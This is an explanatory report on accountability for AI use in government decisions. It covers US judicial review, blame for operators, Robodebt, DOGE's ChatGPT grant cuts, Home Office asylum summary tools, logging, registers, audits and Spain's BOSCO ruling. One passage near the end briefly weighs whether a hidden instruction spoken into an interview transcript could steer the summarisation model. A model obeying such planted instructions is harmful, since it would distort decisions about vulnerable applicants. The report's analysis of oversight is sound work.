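US courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher quotes the Supreme Court's test, under which an agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignores an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if its explanation contradicts the evidence, or is too implausible to be attributed to expertise or a difference of opinion. The court judges the agency on the administrative record, the material it had when it decided, and on the reasons it gave at the time, so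 its lawyers can't defend a rule with new reasons later, even better ones.

This test can catch an AI error even if nobody knows that the agency used AI. In the earlier example, an engineer warns that a brake sensor fails below −20°C. If a summary leaves out the warning and the agency adopts the rule without discussing it, opponents can find the engineer's comment in the record and argue that the agency ignored an important problem.

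The test is less useful against a well-reasoned rule that no official has properly read, such as one the Department of Transportation might adopt from an AI draft. Ascher's argument that proofreading an LLM's draft may not be enough would still apply, because it does not depend on the rule's content. Courts have long insisted that responsibility for a policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer", and they require agencies to fully defend any model they use to inform a rule. But opponents can't make this argument unless they know that an LLM wrote the draft, so Ascher urges them to press for disclosure in court and in their comments on proposed rules.

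Caputo proposes extending the administrative record to cover AI. For each AI system used in an action, the agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" that records the system's purpose, its versions, and how the agency evaluated and monitored it. If an update in effect amended the rule the system applies, a new legal process would be required. Judges would then defer to agencies because they had audited their tools against set standards, rather than because of their expertise.

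A single audit could support thousands of decisions, so relying on it would take less work than examining the tool again in every case. But a tool that passes an audit with 95% accuracy still gets one case in 20 wrong. People in those cases would need the court to look at their own files, and it could be less likely to do so if it defers too much to the audit.

### Blame for the nearest person

The law may hold a minister or an agency responsible, but someone else can still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

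One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators still received much of the blame.

A caseworker with a faulty summary is in a similar position, but can open the transcript, whereas the operators could not see the valve. It is fair to blame a caseworker who had time to read the transcript and didn't, but much less fair if the department has cut the time for each claim because summaries are quicker to read, and then cites its rule that caseworkers must read everything.

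Officials may also feel less responsible when a system leaves them little choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the group, a simulated AI assistant left six, four, two or one of the six actions available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants could also reject all the actions. On the last flight every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

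People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in the other groups. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The restriction made decisions more accurate only when it left a single action, which was also the only case in which people felt less responsible.

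The participants were members of the public in a simulation with no real consequences, and the study measured only how responsible they felt. It is still a useful warning about approval screens. Participants given only one action could reject it, but they rarely did, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone. An official who can reject a draft but has no time to write another may be in a similar position. The experiment did not test whether outsiders would blame the overseer less, so an official could feel little responsibility for an outcome and still be blamed for it.

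### Robodebt and its many offices

Elish's argument fits Robodebt less well. The scheme calculated many debts by averaging annual income without an official examining the case, so there was often no one close to the decision to blame. The Royal Commission had to trace responsibility through ministers, senior officials and lawyers in more than one department.

The Royal Commission's 2023 report found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan might not be lawful. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said no change in the law was needed. The commission criticised Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, for not asking why. He rejected the criticism. In what political theorists call the problem of many hands, officials could pass on a proposal that others had cleared, and ministers could say they had relied on their officials.

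The consequences for individuals came slowly and were mostly modest. The Royal Commission referred six public officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. The anti-corruption commission said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*.

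The Public Service Commission ran separate investigations into 14 current and former public servants. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that the commission had at that point found seven in breach of their obligations. The final total that September was 12. Available sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion.

The anti-corruption body later reopened the matter, heard 39 witnesses in private and published a report in 2026. The witnesses included 28 public servants, four employees of the consulting firm PwC and an ombudsman. The opinion article *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, in Independent Australia, says the report "all but exonerated" Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme.

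The government as a whole had to answer much sooner. It began repaying the money in 2020, and the Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had claimed the debts unlawfully. The court could reach that conclusion without working out which official should have stopped the scheme. Holding the whole organisation responsible therefore helps the people harmed, but it gives each official less reason to speak up.

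### Is a named signatory enough?

Having a named official sign each decision lets everyone know whom to ask, but it may not solve the problem of many hands, because someone else may have added the signature. In April 2025, the US National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over 100 million dollars. The letters carried the signature of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group, had put it there, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

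Two DOGE staff members had run grant descriptions through ChatGPT, asking "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They did not define the term or examine the applications. ChatGPT flagged a grant for an anthology of fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, McDonald testified that the grant was neither DEI-related nor wasteful, but DOGE overruled him.

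In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She found that DOGE, not McDonald, had ended the grants, despite his signature. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

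The ruling is strong evidence that a government can't escape responsibility by blaming software. But establishing who had made the decision took a lawsuit, internal documents and sworn testimony, and a person who is denied a benefit will rarely get that far.

An agency can also be wrong when it says that a person considered the case. In a 2026 case that did not involve AI, the Home Office maintained that it had made an individual decision not to house a detained married couple together. On the second day of the hearing, it conceded that no family accommodation for adults had existed in immigration detention since 2020, according to Solicitors Journal's *FNB v Home Secretary*.

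A signature is more useful when it certifies something specific that the signer can check. After lawyers cited non-existent cases, the UK's immigration tribunal changed its claim form for judicial review. The lawyer must now confirm that every authority cited exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point. Anyone who signs this and cites a false authority should expect a referral to their professional regulator, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives*. It is too early to say whether the new form works, and earlier warnings from the courts did not stop false citations.

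An asylum caseworker could certify having read the whole transcript, but could not honestly certify the summary tool's error rate or the quality of its prompt. A senior official would have to certify those, and that caseworkers had enough time to read. If a summary then left out a beating described on page 37, the caseworker would have to explain why they had missed that page. The senior official would have to explain why the department had used the tool without finding out how often it left such things out.

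## Notice, records and outside checks

Nobody can ask a caseworker why they missed page 37 without first finding out that they missed it. The people who might find out are checking different things, so they need different information:

| | What they want to check | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether the official had the facts right | Notice that the agency used a tool, the summary or score, and a way to correct it |
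| Court | Whether this decision was lawful | The evidence, the reasons and a record of what the official saw |
| Auditor | Whether the tool works and officials check it | Records of many cases, test results and access to the tool itself |
| Legislature | Whether the agency should use the tool at all | A complete list of tools, with their purposes, costs and error rates |

### Telling the person affected

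Applicants could often spot a missing fact at once if they saw the summary. A useful notice would reach them before the decision, rather than in a refusal letter, and give them time to send corrections. It would explain what the tool did and include its summary or score.

The Home Office doesn't tell asylum applicants that it uses AI. When asked in April 2026 how the department informs them and deals with errors, Norris replied that it releases no "process and/or tooling details" to claimants, that AI had not changed this, and that existing quality checks applied. This is consistent with agencies' normal practice of not telling applicants what software they use, but a summary restates the applicant's own testimony. People who comment on Greater Cambridge's local plan can see and change the AI summary of their comment, so they have more protection from a bad summary than asylum applicants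 do.

If an interpreter needed 15 minutes to go through the summary with an applicant and the caseworker needed 10 to deal with the reply, this would use up the 23 minutes that the tool saved in the pilot. It could still be worthwhile if the applicants' corrections prevented enough appeals. At 25 minutes each, 100 cases would take about 42 hours, so if an appeal takes the agency 20 hours, preventing just over two appeals would make up for that time.

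A risk score is harder to correct because an applicant can't judge whether the model gives the right weight to having several addresses. The notice should therefore list the facts behind the score, so that the applicant can point out, for example, that two of the addresses belong to someone else.

From December 2027, when other postponed rules also take effect, the EU's AI Act will require agencies to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them. In the UK, people can already ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data, and Open Rights Group says the Home Office may be breaching data protection law if it denies applicants the chance to correct their summaries. But applicants are unlikely to ask for corrections if they don't know the summaries exist.

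If an applicant asks for another person to review the decision, that person should read the transcript before the summary. Otherwise, if the summary omits a fact, both officials may miss it.

### A log that someone else can use

A court or auditor has to reconstruct what happened, sometimes years later. Here is what a usable log could contain for an invented asylum claim:

| Part of the log | Entry |
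|---|---|
| Input | The exact transcript given to the tool, all 52 pages |
| Model and prompt version | The model's name and release date, and the full text of prompt version 7 |
| Output | The summary as first generated, which mentions threats in May |
| Sources shown | Links to answers 12, 22 and 57, of which the caseworker opened only 22 |
| Official's edits | One corrected village name |
| Reasons | Refused, partly because the applicant "reported no violence" |

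The applicant's lawyer appeals and points out that page 37 describes a beating by the applicant's brother-in-law in June. An investigator can work out how the decision went wrong. The input includes page 37, so the tool received the whole transcript. The beating is missing from the first output, so the caseworker didn't delete it. The instruction in prompt version 7 was to list "harm by the authorities or armed groups", which doesn't cover relatives.

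The team that wrote the prompt therefore has to explain that instruction, and the caseworker has to explain why they relied on the summary. If page 37 had been missing from the input, the investigator would have looked for a fault in the file transfer instead. If the summary had mentioned the beating, the caseworker would have had to explain why they ignored it.

The log also helps people who never appealed. Suppose the agency used prompt version 7 for 3,000 summaries. A search of the matching transcripts finds 240 that describe violence by relatives, but 60 of their summaries leave it out. The agency refused 25 of those 60 claims, so an official can reread those files first. Without version numbers, the agency might have to search every summary it had ever produced.

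The investigator should also run the same transcript several times to see whether the prompt always causes the omission or the model made it by chance. This may not be possible if the model has since changed. Open Rights Group points out that Microsoft's Azure platform, which hosts the Home Office's model, regularly updates and replaces model versions. An agency should therefore save each output rather than rely on reproducing it later.

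Norris told Parliament that the Home Office logs all questions asked of "the tool" and can audit them. Those logs are useful for checking the policy search assistant, but an auditor would also need its answers and the passages it drew on. A log of questions would be little help in checking the summarisation tool, whose main input is a transcript.

Even a full log can't show that a caseworker read a page, only that they opened it, and it may miss a transcript they read in another program. It also contains very sensitive information, so the agency should restrict access and delete the log when it is no longer needed. The AI Act will require agencies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an appeal can easily take longer.

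### Public registers

A legislature can't use case logs to check a tool it doesn't know exists. In the UK, public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing how a tool works, why they use it and how it affects decisions. Central government departments must use it.

The public register had just over 70 records in May 2025, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. One of the recorded tools helps choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

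The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. This excludes tools they identified later and the tools of arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers).

US agencies must list their AI uses every year, with limited exceptions, and report any waivers from the rules for high-impact AI, under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) from OMB, the White House budget office. The 2025 inventory covers 56 agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% increase over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. GovExec started from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's figure implies about 2,100, probably because agencies had added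 entries after the first count.

Neither figure measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out. The inventory also excludes the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. Some entries lack the required identification number, which makes it hard to tell whether a tool that disappears from the list has been retired or only renamed.

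| Country | What the public can see | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 125 records of individual tools | Both asylum tools, and an unknown number of others |
| United States | 3,611 uses | Defence and intelligence; some missing identification numbers |
| Canada | 409 systems from 42 organisations | The first version of the register |
| Australia | Statements from 112 of 126 agencies | 3 not yet published and 11 exempt |

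The Australian figures come from ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, a website that checks the statements every day and saves each change, so an agency can't rewrite its statement unnoticed. It has recorded 436 changes since November 2025. But the statements describe an agency's use of AI in general, so a high publication rate doesn't mean the public can find out about a particular tool. One department's statement consisted entirely of shared template language.

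### Waivers and changed labels

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done shortly after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for its 90 high-impact tools in use, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to development. The State Department had two high-impact tools with no information about how to appeal. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop.

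Few agencies used waivers. The Energy Department used one to skip the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department had labelled the tool as not high-impact.

Agencies can also avoid the safeguards by changing a tool's label. The Energy Department reclassified two Copilot tools as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may be correct, since an office assistant often has little effect on anyone's rights. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that they had decided were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume they are. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Outsiders can't check that claim without seeing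 how officials use the tool, so the inventory should include the evidence for each reclassification.

### Assessments before use and audits afterwards

Some governments require an assessment before an agency starts using a tool. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that departments must complete and publish. The answers about risk produce a score, which determines the system's impact level. Strong safeguards reduce the score by 15%. A system that scores 55% would be at the third of four levels, where a person must make the final decision, but the reduction would move it to the second, where the software may decide. The reduction rewards departments for adding safeguards, but they fill in the questionnaire themselves.

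The AI Act will require public bodies to assess how most listed high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. They will have to describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. They will then have to send the results to a regulator.

An assessment made before launch can't include the error rate in everyday use, so someone also has to check the tool later. National audit offices are well suited to this because they are independent of the agency and can usually demand its internal records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six failed at least one basic requirement. Two years later it counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government and found that only about 5% were in the public register, which the register alone could not have shown.

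### How the checks worked for the asylum tools

The Home Office's two asylum tools are a good test of the UK's arrangements, since they affect serious decisions and the department has used one of them everywhere since July 2025. In October 2026, Open Rights Group found that neither was in the ATRS register. The government's claim about its 2025 target could still be true, because the department may not have identified the tools as in scope by March 2025. But a missing entry doesn't show whether a tool is out of scope, exempt or overdue. Parliament could tell if departments had to publish at least the tool's name and the reason for withholding the rest.

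Norris said the department had assessed both tools' effects on equality and data protection before the pilots, and intended to publish updated equality assessments after the rollout. Open Rights Group has obtained the data protection assessments, but only in redacted form. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office also confirmed it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but both rollouts came later.

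Someone also used the Freedom of Information Act to request material from the evaluation of the pilots. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the ICO, which also oversees that law, decided in June that the department could withhold the material. The ICO accepted that the material related to the formulation of government policy and that some of it had been provided in confidence.

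The ICO doesn't always agree with the Home Office. In *Home Office* (2023), a case about asylum casework, it found that the department could withhold one of three documents, but little more than a third party's name from the other two. The department can also disclose part of how a tool works without disclosing everything. *Decision notice IC-304527-Q0F2* (2024) records that it released some of the rules behind a tool that prioritises immigration cases, with parts blacked out to protect immigration control.

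The figures on failed summaries since the rollout came from a freedom of information reply, not from any register or published assessment. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit, according to Open Rights Group. The chief inspector surveyed caseworkers about the tools for a report on asylum casework, but their answers can't reveal omissions they didn't notice.

### Spain's BOSCO ruling

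Spain's Supreme Court considered a similar refusal in 2025, involving a much simpler program. BOSCO determines who qualifies for an electricity discount for people on low incomes and some other groups. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag without reasons. The company has to follow the result.

In 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's specifications, test results and source code, which is the program as its developers wrote it. The government had to hand over the specifications and test results but refused to release the code, and two lower courts upheld the refusal. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that the foundation revealed in 2019 that errors in BOSCO were preventing eligible people from getting the discount. In court, Civio said that the program refused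 some widows and asked large families for a consent that the law didn't require.

The government's lawyers argued that applicants could challenge a refusal without the code, by showing that they met the legal conditions. They also said that the state owned the copyright, and that attackers could use the code to find weaknesses and reach linked databases. Those databases hold information such as whether an applicant is disabled or a victim of gender-based violence.

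In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo ordered the government to give Civio the code. It accepted that copyright protected the program, but noted that copyright exists mainly to reward creators, which matters less when the state has written a program for public purposes. The government could limit any harm by making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement or forbidding it to share the code.

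The Tribunal Supremo also accepted that disclosure could make security weaknesses more serious. But this is true of any program, so treating it as decisive would keep all government code secret. The law requires courts to weigh the risk against the public interest in each case, and the lower courts had not done so. The Tribunal Supremo added that outside scrutiny can uncover weaknesses, and noted that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

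It found that an explanation of what BOSCO was meant to do was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check exactly whether the program followed the law. For example, a specification could correctly say that people on a minimum pension qualify, while the code checks for only one type of pension. An automatic program would then repeat the mistake for everyone with another type.

The ruling doesn't bind British courts, and it concerned a program that in effect made the decision. It would also be harder to apply to an LLM. BOSCO's code contains all of its rules, but nobody can tell from the Home Office's prompt alone how often the model leaves something out. An outsider would have to run the tool on test transcripts to get the kind of certainty the Spanish court wanted.

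### Reasons for secrecy and ways around them

The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* accepts that some information should stay private, for instance if publishing it would harm law enforcement or a company's commercial interests, or help people game a process. Often, though, an agency can meet the concern without keeping everything secret:

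| Reason | When it is strongest | What the agency could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Weaknesses in the tool could expose linked databases | Test results to the public, and the code or prompt to an inspector on a secure computer |
| Gaming | People could avoid a fraud flag by changing one detail | The kinds of data used to the public, and the exact weights and threshold to an auditor |
| Supplier confidentiality | The supplier's method is what it sells | Access for auditors and courts under a confidentiality agreement, guaranteed in the contract |
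| Unfinished policy | Ministers are still deciding whether to use the tool | The evaluation, once the tool goes into use |
| Cost | Staff would have to find and redact documents by hand | A standard record for each tool, and figures from a searchable log |

A British government department can refuse a freedom of information request that would take more than 24 hours of staff time to answer. It can therefore refuse to count caseworkers' edits if they are scattered across thousands of files, whereas counting them in one searchable log might take only a few minutes.

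The Home Office's reasons for keeping the asylum summarisation prompt secret, cyber security and abuse of the system, look fairly weak. Knowing the prompt would make it easier to write a hidden instruction to the model, but an applicant would have to say that instruction aloud to an interviewer to get it into the transcript. Abuse of the system is a limited concern too, because the legal criteria for asylum are already public. Even if the department is right, it could show the prompt to the chief inspector. Open Rights Group has called on the department to request an inspection of the tools.

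Confidential access works only if the inspector has the skill and time to test the tool and the freedom to publish the findings. Confidentiality can also keep the public from learning that a tool exists. The AI Act, for example, requires public authorities to register high-risk systems for asylum, migration and law enforcement in a part of the EU database that only regulators can see. A court can also examine secret material, but only after someone brings a case.

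None of these is a good reason not to give applicants the summaries of their own interviews. A summary contains what the applicant has already told the Home Office and reveals little about the supplier's model. The department would need some time to send the summaries and read the replies, but it could start with the claims it intends to refuse.
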